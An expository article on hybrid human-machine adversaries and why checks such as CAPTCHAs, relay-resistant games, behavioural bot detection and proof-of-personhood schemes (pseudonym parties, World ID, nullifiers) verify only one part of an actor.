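# Hybrid human-AI adversaries and checks that verify only one part of them

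## What it means to check one part of a hybrid actor

A hybrid actor is a person or group and one or more machines acting together. A hybrid adversary is a hybrid actor with hostile aims. Many common safeguards test only one part of such an actor. A website has visitors solve a CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A bank matches a face to a passport. An employer requires someone to approve what a program is about to do, and an AI developer tests whether a model can do something dangerous on its own. These become single-component checks when somebody relies on the result as if it described the whole actor. The result can be correct about the tested part while another part makes the decisions or does the work.

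The relying party is whoever acts on the result of a check. The term comes from digital identity, where the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses it only for an entity that relies on a verifier's statement of who someone is, typically to process a transaction or grant access to a system. The same glossary defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic key, to show that the account is one's own. Even in an ordinary login, then, the relying party infers who someone is from the verifier's test of what they hold. For hybrid actors, a check is, more broadly, any procedure that establishes a fact about some part of an actor and on which a relying party then acts.

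A hypothetical ticket seller allows four tickets per account. A reseller wants 2,000 tickets for one concert and so needs 500 accounts. The seller is the relying party, and its limit is useful only if 500 accounts represent roughly 500 buyers. The reseller's accounts might be the work of 500 people, one person with a program, or a program and a few hundred strangers who each helped it for a minute.

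### Four forms of hybrid

A program can plan a task, do most of the work, and pay a person for the step it cannot do. Solver services, which answer CAPTCHAs for paying customers, have long sold this kind of human work. The market now covers more general tasks. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* invites AI agents, meaning models that take actions with little or no step-by-step direction, to hire people to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event. The company advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile doesn't guarantee that a worker will turn up, so the number is better evidence of interest in the trade than of its size.

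In another arrangement, the person is the principal and an AI agent operates the account for them. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), existing categories fit this arrangement badly. The agent is software, so it is not an ordinary user, but its authority comes from the account holder, so it is not an independent business either. On this analysis, the law has not settled whether account holders may choose an agent to exercise rights they already have.

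A verified person can also lend an account to an operator. This is puppeteering if the person then turns up only to pass the checks. *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, 1987) describes a version of it in which Alice rents her electronic passport to Brigitte, who cannot get a visa. Alice earns money and, while Brigitte travels under her name, has a perfect alibi for any crime she commits at home. The paper compares the deal to Russian roulette because Brigitte can also commit a crime as Alice, and nobody will believe Alice's explanation.

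Finally, a novice can take advice from a model but perform every act by hand. A test of the novice alone might find too little knowledge to do harm, and a test of the model alone might find no means of acting in the physical world. Both results could be right without showing what the pair can do together.

These forms have no sharp boundaries between them. Researchers of social media have used the word "cyborg" for mixed accounts since at least 2010, when Chu and colleagues defined one as a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot". *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) notes that nobody had settled how much automation turns a person into a cyborg, or how much human attention turns a bot into one. It was unclear, for example, whether the term covered someone who schedules posts in advance, or a broadcaster's automatic feed with an editor who occasionally steps in. This ambiguity mattered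 in practice because any level of human engagement was enough to throw off the best academic bot detectors of the time.

Most hybrid activity is innocent. A blind person who browses with a screen reader or an AI assistant is a hybrid actor, and so is a fan whose program books a seat when sales open in the middle of the night. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, notes that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." A server cannot see the end user behind a request, and a fan who wants two seats may be running the same software as a reseller who wants 2,000. A rule against all hybrid actors would turn away the fan and the blind customer, and could still let in a reseller who pays people to click.

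### The faulty inference

A check can prove that a human took part without showing whether a human controls what follows. It is a mistake to treat that proof as evidence of control.

*Verification of a human in the loop*, Naor's early proposal for tests of the CAPTCHA type, suggested verifying that a human is "making a query" to a web service by posing a challenge that people can answer and programs often cannot. A correct answer shows only that a human answered the challenge, but it is easy to take it as proof that the same human is making the query. For a long time that was a reasonable assumption, because there was seldom anyone else who could be making it.

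The same mistake appears in newer systems that use typing rhythm to detect human authorship. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, showed that such checks can confirm that a human operated the keyboard but not that the human originated the text. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.35 to 0.55 between content complexity and slower typing when people compose, compared with less than 0.15 when they copy a text. A check based on that pattern gets closer to what the relying party cares about, but it still would not reveal where the writer got the argument.

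### Time, control and scale

Three separate gaps lie between taking part and controlling what follows. They need different remedies, so it is worth keeping them apart.

The time gap exists because the check comes before the act. For example, a person might open an account with the ticket seller in March, and a program might use it in June. NIST describes a session as beginning with an authentication event, after which the subscriber's software presents a secret to show that it belongs to the session. The standard remedy is reauthentication, which NIST defines as confirming the subscriber's "continued presence and intent" during a long session. This shortens the gap to the time between checks.

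The control gap is that the verified part may not be the part that decides, even at the moment of the check. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) describes a very clear case, a person who wears an earpiece and repeats a chatbot's words exactly, which it calls an "echoborg". In one of its experiments, 41 people expected a ten-minute chat with another participant. Twenty-one read the chatbot's replies on a screen, and 14 of them said afterwards that they felt they had been talking to a machine. The other 20 sat face to face with a young woman who spoke the chatbot's words, and only 3 of them said the same.

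Fifteen of those 20 did, however, suspect that she was acting or working from a script, so they attributed the oddness to her. In a separate experiment, where interrogators knew they were trying to detect a machine, giving the chatbot a human speaker did not improve its chance of passing. The chatbots also dated from 2013 and 2014 and were weak; a current model would give listeners much less reason for suspicion. The idea goes back to the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who ran similar experiments from 1981 with a hidden human supplying the words. According to *Voices off*, a history of that work, apparently none of the people who conversed with his speakers spotted the ruse.

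The scale gap arises when one verified part is used for many acts. Its best-known form is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain more votes, accounts or access than it is due. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* named the problem and gave it a short formal treatment, for computer networks with no central authority to vouch for anyone. The paper distinguishes an entity, which actually exists, from an identity, the label it presents to others. Without outside help, two entities can prove they are distinct only by performing a task that one entity could not perform alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once.

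Two of Douceur's results apply well to checks on people. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system must admit can present at least ρ identities. And if the system does not test all identities at the same time, a single attacker can present as many as it likes, because it can use its resources to pass as one identity and, when that test ends, reuse them to pass as the next.

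Douceur was writing about processor time and bandwidth, but human attention has the same property. Suppose the ticket seller sets a half-minute puzzle for every new account. The reseller's 500 accounts then require 250 minutes of human work, which one person can do in an afternoon. Each of the seller's 500 results correctly shows that a human was present, but it was the same human every time. Douceur did find a partial exception in storage. A verifier can make each identity keep a large file and repeatedly request pieces of it, so the disk space can't be reused for another identity. But a participant whose disk is full of test data has little room for anything else, and customers would probably object to a similar demand on their attention.

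Closing one gap does not close the others. If the seller moves the puzzle from sign-up to the moment of purchase, the time gap shrinks, but the person solving it may still be a hired worker who doesn't know what is on sale. If the seller manages to limit each person to one account, the reseller can no longer create 500 identities alone and must find 500 people willing to lend theirs. That is a real obstacle, but it does not narrow the control gap.

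### The relay problem

Cryptographers encountered the control gap decades ago in the relay, in which someone passes a challenge to another party who can answer it and returns the answer as their own. *Security of Distance-Bounding* (2017), a survey of the field, traces the idea to a chess puzzle that John Conway described in 1976. A novice plays two grandmasters by post, taking Black against one and White against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move into the other game, sends the reply back as his own, and continues this way until the games end. The grandmasters are in fact playing each other, so the novice either wins one game or draws both, even if he doesn't know the rules of chess.

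Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio turned this into an attack on the Fiat-Shamir identification protocol, which was then new. The protocol works roughly as follows. An authority publishes a large number n, the product of two primes that it keeps secret. Alice receives a secret number s, and anyone can compute its square, m = s² mod n, from her public details. Nobody can feasibly recover s from m without the primes. To prove who she is, Alice picks a random number r and sends t = r² mod n. The verifier answers with a random bit. Alice replies with r if the bit is 0 and r × s if it is 1, and the verifier checks that the square of her reply mod n equals t in the first case or t × m mod n in the second. An impostor can prepare for only one value of the bit, so he passes k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is below one in a million for 20 rounds. The exchange also reveals nothing about s, a property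 known as zero knowledge.

Desmedt and colleagues named their attack the mafia fraud after a remark by Adi Shamir, one of the scheme's inventors, who had told a reporter that he could go to a Mafia-owned store a million times and its owners would still be unable to pass themselves off as him. In the attack, Alice eats at a restaurant whose owner belongs to a gang. As she gets ready to pay, the owner signals by secret radio to a partner in a jeweller's shop, who picks out a diamond and claims to be Alice. The owner sends Alice's number t to the partner, who gives it to the jeweller. The partner sends back the jeweller's random bit, the owner puts it to Alice as his own, and the gang relays her reply to the jeweller. Every round succeeds with certainty because the answers really are Alice's, and she unknowingly proves her identity to the jeweller for the partner's purchase. The gang never learns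 her secret s and doesn't need to.

Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991), in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, noted that making the verifier prove his identity too does not help, since the gang can forward those messages as well. They also described a variant in which Alice cooperates, answering from a distance while an accomplice crosses a border under her name. Their remedy was to keep the card inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals until the protocol has finished.

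Distance bounding, which cryptographers introduced in 1993, uses timing instead of an enclosure. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* explains that one can catch the cheat in the chess story by fixing in advance when each grandmaster should respond and then checking the timing of the moves. In the electronic version, the verifier sends a single-bit challenge and measures the time T until the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the device needs time p to compute its answer, it is at most c(T − p)/2 away, where c is the speed of light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a door that should open only for a card within three metres can allow about 20 nanoseconds on top of p. Relaying the signal through a restaurant across town takes thousands of nanoseconds, so the door would reject it.

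This works well against relays between machines, provided the device answers almost instantly, but it works badly with people. A signal can reach any point on Earth and return in a fraction of a second, while a person takes seconds to answer a puzzle, and the time varies. In the few echoborg conversations that Corti and Gillespie timed, the average pause before a reply was roughly four to six seconds, with a standard deviation of three or four seconds, so a relay's delay would be too small to detect against that variation.

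Even perfect timing would only limit how far away the responding device can be, which is not what the relying party wants to know. It would not show whether Alice or Brigitte is carrying the card. Bengio and colleagues quote the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who wrote that a system that does not examine the person's body is "identifying the key rather than the individual". Timing also cannot show whose instructions the holder is following, because those can arrive an hour before the protocol starts or come from a model running on the holder's own phone. If the reseller pays 500 people to sit at their own computers and buy four tickets each, there is no relay for a timing check to detect.

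## The case for testing whether a human is present

The main argument for CAPTCHAs is that they remove most of the advantage of using software. Without a test, one program can act for thousands of people, but a reseller who has to pay 500 people loses most of that advantage. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) describes bots that signed up for thousands of free email accounts every minute. It also describes a November 1999 poll on the website Slashdot, which asked which university had the best graduate school in computer science. Slashdot recorded voters' IP addresses to stop people voting twice, but students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. If every vote had required a ten-second puzzle, MIT's total would have taken about 59 hours of human work.

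A test can be worth having even if attackers often pass it, because it makes attacks more expensive. If each attempt costs an attacker c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average, and the attack is profitable only if a success is worth more than that. An honest user spends about as much effort per puzzle as a hired worker does, so the test burdens attackers more than users only because a user takes it once and an attacker takes it thousands of times.

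CAPTCHAs therefore work best where each act is worth very little, such as creating a spam account or voting in a poll. They protect ticket sellers much less. If a reseller makes $20 on each ticket, an account that buys four is worth $80, and paying someone for the half minute it takes to solve a CAPTCHA costs a small fraction of that.

The other half of the argument is that a site can change its puzzle faster than an attacker can rebuild a solver. Von Ahn and colleagues contrast this with encryption. An encrypted file may have to stay secret for years, even from programs that nobody has written yet, while a CAPTCHA has to hold only for the short time the user has to answer. If somebody writes a program that passes, the site can switch to a different kind of puzzle, and the program can't undo the site's earlier blocks.

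This is a good argument against a solver that does only one thing, such as reading one company's distorted words, but not against a hired worker, who can solve any new puzzle that the site's customers can. General-purpose models also weaken it, because nobody has to rebuild them for each new puzzle. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) accept in *NGCAPTCHA* that large vision-language models now solve both text and image CAPTCHAs reliably, and their design relies more on cost.

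In that design, before the site shows any puzzle, the user's browser must find a number that, when hashed with a random value from the server, gives a result starting with 16 zero bits. That takes about 65,000 tries on average, or one to two seconds. The user then picks out pictures that contain visual illusions, which ten informal testers did in three to five seconds. Ding and colleagues estimate that passing 100,000 of these tests would take several days of computing. But they suppose that a well-equipped attacker might need only half a second for each, or about 14 hours for all of them. That is hardly prohibitive, and they say themselves that the hashing makes attacks "more expensive, not impossible".

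### Naor's proposal

Rui and Liu (2004), in *ARTiFACIAL*, date Naor's proposal to 1996. Naor also suggested using the idea against junk mail. Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, lists the four properties that Naor wanted the problems in such a test to have:

- A computer can generate many instances automatically, together with their solutions.
- People can solve any instance quickly and with few errors, and can answer by choosing from a menu or typing a few characters.
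- The best known programs fail a significant percentage of the time, even if their authors know exactly how the site generates the problems.
- The problem is short to describe and takes up little space on the screen.

A computer can have the answer to a problem that computers can't solve if it starts from the answer, so the first and third properties don't contradict each other. A program picks a word at random and distorts a picture of it, which is easy, but recovering the word from the picture is hard. The third property also contains the cost argument, because it only requires programs to fail often, not always.

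All four are properties of the puzzle. None of them concerns the connection between whoever solves it and whoever sends the request.

The search engine AltaVista built the first working test for a human user in 1997, to stop programs from adding pages to its index. The test showed distorted characters and, according to von Ahn and colleagues, its designers meant it to defeat only off-the-shelf text-recognition software. In 2000, Udi Manber of Yahoo told researchers at Carnegie Mellon that bots were joining Yahoo's chat rooms to advertise websites, and challenged them to find a way to tell bots from people. The term CAPTCHA came out of that work.

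### The 2003 definition

Von Ahn and colleagues wanted to put these tests on the same footing as cryptography. They point out that nobody can prove a test people pass will always defeat programs, because the human brain can be seen as a program that passes it. Cryptographers, similarly, have not been able to prove that factoring large numbers is hard, so they assume it is and prove that anyone who breaks the system could also factor. The 2003 paper assumes that certain unsolved problems in AI are hard and proves that a program that passes the test could solve them.

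The first of the definition's two parts concerns people. A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β. The only way to establish this is to try the test on people. A test with α = 0.9 can qualify even if a tenth of people always fail it, and in practice the people who fail are not a random tenth. W3C (2005), the web standards body, warned that reading distorted text "comes at a huge price" to blind, visually impaired and dyslexic users. Yet W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019) accepts the aim of checking for a human, noting that even a login does not protect sites well enough and that site operators still need to know that a user is human.

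The second part concerns programs. An AI problem consists of a set of instances S, a probability distribution D over them, and a function f that gives the right answers. A program (δ, τ)-solves the problem if, within time τ, it correctly answers an instance drawn from D with probability at least δ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program (δ, τ)-solves it and AI researchers agree that it would be hard to write one that does.

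A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and there is a hard AI problem P and a program A such that, if any program B passes the test with probability greater than η, A can solve P using B as a subroutine. So anyone who writes a program that passes this often has also solved a problem that AI researchers consider unsolved.

A test called MATCHA shows how such a proof works. The verifier has a public collection of N images. It flips a coin to decide whether to show the user an image with a distorted copy of that image or of a different one. The user says whether the two match. A wrong answer fails, a correct "yes" passes, and a correct "no" leads to another round.

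Now suppose program B is good at this, and somebody hands you a distorted image and asks which of the N originals it came from. You can show B the distorted image next to each original in turn, collect the originals that B says match, and pick one of them at random. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that if B passes MATCHA with probability η, this procedure finds the right original with probability

δ ≥ η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

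With 1,000 images, a program that passes 99.9% of the time would identify the original at least a third of the time. One that passes 99% of the time would identify it at least 4.7% of the time, which is 47 times better than chance. But a program that always answers "yes" passes half the time, and its bound is 0.05%, which is worse than guessing. The theorem is therefore useful only for programs that nearly always pass, and the verifier has to repeat the test to rule out programs that pass by luck.

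They also recommend repetition as a general remedy when programs improve. If people pass with probability β and programs with a smaller probability η, a site can set several puzzles in a row and require a minimum score. The number of puzzles it needs grows with 1/(β − η)², so it rises quickly as the gap narrows. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) gives figures for FLIP, a test of common-sense reasoning, which people solved with 95% accuracy and the best AI teams with 76%. If each attempt is independent, a site that sets 20 of these puzzles and requires 18 correct answers would admit 92% of people and 11% of programs. Repetition also lengthens the test, and Rui and Liu thought that any test longer than 30 seconds was losing its practical use.

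The paper also requires that the test's code and data be public, so that the attacker lacks only the random choices behind each puzzle. Otherwise a program could pass by obtaining a secret list of answers, without any advance in AI. von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004), in *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*, call the result a win-win because either the test works or somebody has solved a useful problem. By then, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed Yahoo's test more than 80% of the time. This was progress in reading text, but the benefit to Yahoo is less clear.

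### The person outside the theorem

Program B in the definition has no access to a human. Suppose the reseller's program sends each picture to a worker and returns the worker's answer. It passes about as often as the worker would. Using it in the MATCHA procedure gives a program that recognises distorted images, but a person is doing the recognising, so nobody has solved an AI problem. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this attacker.

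Repeating the test doesn't help distinguish the worker from the customer, because repetition only magnifies an existing difference in success rates, and both succeed at rate β.

The 2003 paper comes close to this point when it describes a way to hide messages in pictures. The recipient needs a program that can recognise distorted images, and the paper notes that a human could do this step instead. It dismisses the idea as impractical because each bit of the message requires many images and the person would give up. That objection is fair for hidden messages, but it doesn't rule out a human solving CAPTCHAs for a program, because a CAPTCHA has to be quick for people.

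*Cryptography Using Captcha Puzzles*, by Kumarasubramanian, Ostrovsky and colleagues, models a human as an oracle, a black box that solves any puzzle a program sends it in one step. This divides machines into two classes, since the puzzles are hard for ordinary programs but easy for programs with access to the oracle.

They then notice that the questions a program sends to a person reveal something about what the program is doing, and they build cryptographic protocols on that fact. Secure protocols exist for every efficiently computable task in a model where the security proof has access to all of these questions, but the same standard of security is impossible for most tasks in a model where some remain hidden. A website is much closer to the second model, since it never sees the messages between the reseller's program and the worker.

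### From puzzles to scores and sessions

The large providers stopped relying on puzzles as programs got better at solving them. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile replaced the puzzle with a behavioural risk score. The software looks for signs of abnormal behaviour, and the site decides how to respond to a bad score, such as by demanding more proof or refusing the request. This greatly benefits honest users, most of whom never see a puzzle.

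The change also gives up the 2003 guarantee that an attacker would have to solve a stated AI problem. The attacker now only has to imitate a pattern of behaviour. The defence also depends partly on secrecy, which the 2003 definition had ruled out.

Cloudflare's Precursor, which launched in July 2026, extends this from single moments to the whole visit. Turnstile runs nearly 3 billion times a day, mostly at points such as login and checkout, and could detect little of what happened in between. Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that bots can now use real browsers and pass individual CAPTCHAs, but have trouble behaving like a person for long. People move a mouse in arcs around the wrist, with a slight tremor, and there is a delay between seeing a box and clicking it. Bots tend to move the mouse in straight lines or mathematically perfect curves, and adding random noise doesn't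 reproduce the rhythm of a real session.

Precursor adds a script to each page. The script records pointer movements, the timing of keystrokes (but not which keys), and whether the page is visible, and regularly sends this data to Cloudflare. Cloudflare's software compares the signals with one another, for example by checking that typing happens only while a text field is selected. The record is kept when the page reloads, and according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026), the system rechecks a visitor's clearance when behaviour changes.

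This is an improvement against hybrids in which a worker solves a puzzle and a program then takes over. The behaviour after the puzzle should look different from a person's, so the time gap between check and act becomes much smaller. Elmore and Wolters also argue again that the check makes a bot developer's work harder, since simulating an entire session is harder to build and maintain than a single convincing click. They publish no error rates, however, so it is hard to say how much harder, or how many honest visitors the system flags by mistake.

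Longer observation does not close the control gap. A person following a model's instructions from a second screen still moves the mouse and types like a human. A customer whose assistant books a seat looks automated for the whole visit, and watching longer only makes that clearer. According to Cloudflare figures reported in The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*, automated traffic already makes up about 57% of web requests. Some of it comes from tools used by people the site would like to serve. The monitoring also reduces privacy. CyberInsider, a security news site, called Precursor a significant expansion of browser monitoring, although Cloudflare says it does not tie the signals to accounts or lasting profiles.

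### Games that resist relays

Other researchers kept the puzzle and tried to make it hard to relay to someone else. People's reaction times vary too much for distance bounding, but a moving game makes the user respond to the screen continuously, so a delay makes the user do worse. For example, the user might have to drag a moving ship onto the sea. If a program sends a snapshot to a worker elsewhere, the ship will have moved by the time the answer comes back.

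A program working alone has the opposite problem. It can keep up with the ship but lacks the knowledge that ships belong on the sea. In *Gaming the Game*, Gao, Mohamed and colleagues combined the two, with software keeping pace with the game and a person supplying the understanding. They built four games, because the law restricted attacks on commercial ones, and tested 36 variants. The combination was 100% accurate and needed less than four seconds of computation. Honest players also finished every game, in up to about 11 seconds, but got 3–9% of their drags wrong. The four seconds cover only the software's share of the work, so they can't be compared directly with the players' 11.

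This is direct evidence against testing the parts separately. The designers had good reasons to think that software and a remote worker would each struggle alone, but the pair won every time.

A later design makes the objects hard for software to follow. *Emerging Image Game CAPTCHAs for Resisting Automated and Human-Solver Relay Attacks* (Gao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2015) describes a game that hides five moving characters in visual noise. A single frame reveals almost nothing, and a shape appears only when the eye follows it across many frames. The game runs at 40 frames a second. A slow connection drops some of these frames, so the motion becomes jerky and the characters disappear into the noise.

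When the researchers streamed the game to workers in India over a slow connection, the workers solved fewer than 1% of the challenges. Workers in the United States, close to the simulated attacker and on a fast connection, solved about 13%. The researchers also trained a classifier that was about 65% accurate at recognising the playing style of someone watching a stream. If it catches 65% of the 13% of attempts that succeed, roughly 5% of relayed attempts get through, which fits the overall detection rate of about 95% that they report.

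These are strong results against a distant worker. But the difference between India and the United States also shows that the test measures connection quality, and a worker at the attacker's own computer has no connection delay. The protection against a combined attack depends on software being unable to interpret the noisy images, which was true of the image-processing techniques of 2015. So a game designed to resist relays still depends on an unsolved AI problem.

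### Tests that admit only machines

Some website operators now want to keep people out. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and Xu and colleagues worry that a human could pose as an agent there, gain the other agents' trust and feed them false information. Several projects had already built tests to check that a user is an agent, but Xu and colleagues found that a ten-line script could pass most of them because they involved tasks like computing a hash. Their own test, aCAPTCHA, has to exclude simple scripts as well as people.

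In each of three rounds, the test gives the visitor a dense technical text averaging 682 tokens (roughly 500 words) and 15 seconds to answer a question that requires combining details from different paragraphs. Later texts refer back to earlier ones. This excludes scripts, which can't understand the text, and people, who can't read it in time. At ordinary speeds, a person needs about 136 seconds to read the text and 11 to type the answer, so Xu and colleagues put the human minimum at 148 seconds a round.

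They tested this on Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, in 20 sessions. Its median time was 7.1 seconds a round, and it stayed within the time limit in 18 sessions. It did less well at answering correctly. A failure ends the session, and the 20 sessions produced only 47 of a possible 60 rounds, so at least seven must have ended before the third round. The human times come from published reading and typing speeds, not from people taking the test. This is less of a problem because the margin is nearly tenfold, and human reading speed will not increase that much.

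The margin applies only to a person working alone, though. Xu and colleagues also consider a human with an AI assistant. They argue that the answer will be late if the human does any of the work, and that a model that does all of it counts as an agent and should pass. They concede that the test can't exclude a person who meets the time limit using outside tools.

A person who wants to get into Moltbook can have a model answer the three questions, which takes about 20 seconds, and then write every post by hand. This is the reverse of a bot relying on a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Xu and colleagues expect their test to become more reliable as models get faster and people don't. That seems right for a person working unaided, but faster models also make it easier for anyone to use one to pass the test.

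## The case for counting unique people

A service can count people instead of trying to tell people and machines apart. If each person can hold only one account, the ticket seller doesn't need to know whether a fan or a program is clicking. The reseller needs a different person for each account, however good the software is.

Proof of personhood refers to methods of showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same system. Their main advantage over CAPTCHAs is that they don't get weaker as models get better at reading pictures or moving a mouse. According to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), they do require that AI remain unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. But software can't appear in person at an office, and if AI could break modern cryptography, the seller's card payments would be unsafe too.

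Douceur's results on Sybil attacks leave two ways to count people reliably. One is to test everyone at once, as pseudonym parties do. The other, used by World ID and most other designs, is to have an authority keep a record of whom it has already counted.

### Pseudonym parties

Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, develops a proposal that he and Strauss made in 2008. People who want a vote or an account gather in person, and each leaves with one anonymous digital token, without showing a passport or giving a name. The scheme relies on each person having one body, which can be in only one place at a time.

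With a few dozen people, the procedure is informal. Each person's phone creates a token and displays it as a QR code. An organiser scans all the codes and sends the resulting list to everyone present. Each person checks that the list has as many tokens as there are people in the room and that their own token is on it, and then signs it. Anyone who sees the organiser scan somebody twice can refuse to sign and go to a different party next time.

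When hundreds of people attend, nobody can remember who has already had a turn. Everyone therefore enters a lobby before a deadline, and the organisers then close the doors. People leave the lobby one at a time for the main event, such as a concert, and an organiser scans one code per person at the exit. Nobody can go back in, and anyone may film the process. For thousands of people, the same process needs several exits, barriers and guards. Groups in different cities hold their parties at the same time so that nobody can attend two.

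The tokens expire at the next party, perhaps a month or a year later. This limits the damage from a stolen token and lets someone who has lost their phone, documents and even memory get a new token by turning up. Ford wants digital personhood to be inclusive, equal, secure and private, and argues that federated parties are currently the only plausible way to meet all four goals.

That may be right in theory, but people have to turn up to the parties on time, again and again, for something they may need only to buy a concert ticket. Ford himself lists people who can't make the appointed time as a problem to solve. Another problem is dishonest organisers who invent attendees. People in the room can count heads, but everyone else depends on witnesses, photos and videos. Footage of a crowd was hard to fake when Ford was writing in 2020. It is much easier now, so this part of the scheme does depend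 on AI being bad at faking it.

A few projects have tried the idea. According to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025), the currencies PopCoin and Encointer use physical gatherings to hand out tokens. C4DT's catalogue entry for the project at Ford's own laboratory, *Proof-of-Personhood*, lists the centre's support as inactive.

### World ID

World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, replaces the gathering with a scan of the iris. People can enrol at any time, but the system has to compare each newcomer with everyone who came before. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* and WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service* describe the original procedure:

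1. The user's phone creates a pair of keys. The private key stays on the phone.
2. The user visits an Orb, a camera about the size of a football, which photographs their irises and computes an iris code, a compact numerical description of the pattern.
3. A server compares this code with the codes of everyone who has already enrolled.
4. If nothing matches, the system adds the user's public key to a list on the Ethereum blockchain.
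5. When a website later asks for proof, the phone shows that its owner holds the private key for some entry on the list. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, so the website doesn't learn which entry.

World later split the comparison among several parties so that none of them holds a readable iris code. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports about 50 million comparisons a second, when almost 7 million people had enrolled. If each enrolled person requires one comparison, checking a newcomer would take about a seventh of a second.

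Accuracy is harder to scale than speed. Suppose two different people's codes match by accident with probability f. When N people have enrolled, the system wrongly refuses an honest newcomer with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If f were one in a billion, this would be about 1.8% with 18 million people enrolled, but 63% with a billion. Matching must therefore become stricter as the system grows, which makes it more likely to miss a real match when somebody who already has a World ID comes back for another. Neither error requires technical skill from an attacker.

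### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues, led by authors from OpenAI, Harvard and Microsoft, describe what any such system should achieve without choosing a method. A personhood credential has to meet two requirements. First, the issuer must give each person at most one credential, and either make it expire or regularly check that the original holder still has it. Second, the holder must be able to use it at different services without the services or the issuer being able to connect those uses, even if they share their records.

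The issuer can establish uniqueness with biometrics, with existing identification such as a passport or tax number, or with a web of trust, in which people already in the system vouch for others. A web of trust is good at showing that someone exists but less good at showing that they have enrolled only once, because a person with two separate circles of friends may get a credential through each. An issuer that relies on existing identification doesn't need to meet the applicant, because getting a passport already required an offline step.

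Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but a person can get credentials from several issuers. Adler and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a single issuer would enforce the limit better but would have great power over people who had nowhere else to go. If the ticket seller accepts three issuers, the reseller needs only 167 people to open 500 accounts. This weakens the limit, but the number of accounts the reseller can open still depends on the number of people.

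The same limit makes bans more effective. Today a suspended user can return with a new email address, but a service that recognises the credential can keep that person out without knowing their name.

### How a nullifier works

A service must detect when the same credential is used again, even if it never learns which credential it is. The usual solution is a nullifier, a value that the holder computes from their own secret and the service's name. Adler and colleagues compare it to techniques in electronic cash that stop people from spending a coin twice.

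Many systems use a hash function for this, but a version with remainders is easier to follow by hand. Suppose everyone uses the prime number p = 23, and the system assigns the number 2 to the ticket seller and 3 to an online forum. A holder with secret s computes the nullifier for a service with number g as

gˢ mod p,

which is the remainder when gˢ is divided by p. Alice's secret is 7. At the ticket seller she gets 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. The seller stores 13 and opens her account. If she tries to open another, the calculation gives 13 again, and the seller refuses. Bob's secret is 4, so his nullifier is 16 and he can register.

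At the forum, Alice gets 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2, and Bob gets 12. The seller's records contain 13 and 16, and the forum's contain 2 and 12, so the two lists have no entries in common. With numbers of realistic size, the seller and the forum could compare lists and still have no practical way to tell which entries belong to the same person.

The example is too small to be secure, because anyone could try every possible secret. Real versions use numbers with hundreds of digits. The services' numbers must also have no known relationship. Here, 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, so somebody who noticed this could raise Alice's 13 to the eighth power, get a remainder of 2, and find her at the forum. Systems avoid this by deriving each number from a hash of the service's name, so nobody knows the exponent that connects two of them.

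Alice could also try to cheat by sending a random number instead of 13, so she has to send a zero-knowledge proof that her secret belongs to some key on the issuer's list and that she used this same secret to compute the nullifier.

A service can include more than its name in the calculation. World ID's code documentation defines a nullifier by the user, the relying party and the action. Ethereum IPTF, a collection of privacy techniques for the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of adding the date, which allows one session per person per day. It warns that too broad a scope lets services link their users, while too narrow a scope makes the limit ineffective. If the ticket seller added the name of the concert, it could enforce its limit for each concert without being able to tell that Alice went to two of them. If it also added the date, the same people could buy four more tickets every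 day.

If Alice loses her phone and the secret on it, and the issuer gives her a new secret, her nullifiers change and the seller takes her for a new customer. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that easy replacement weakens the limit, while difficult replacement locks out honest people. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, the April 2026 version of World ID moved the credential from a single device to an account that supports recovery and new keys. Since the nullifier depends on the user, replacing a phone presumably doesn't make its owner look like a new customer.

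### What the cryptography guarantees

In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) set out to give these systems a formal foundation. They combine personhood credentials with relationship credentials, which people issue to one another as evidence of reputation and real-world contact. They have three security goals: one person should not be able to pass as many (Sybil-resistance), a claim to be a person should rest on a genuine credential (authenticated personhood), and services should not be able to connect a person's activities across contexts (unlinkability).

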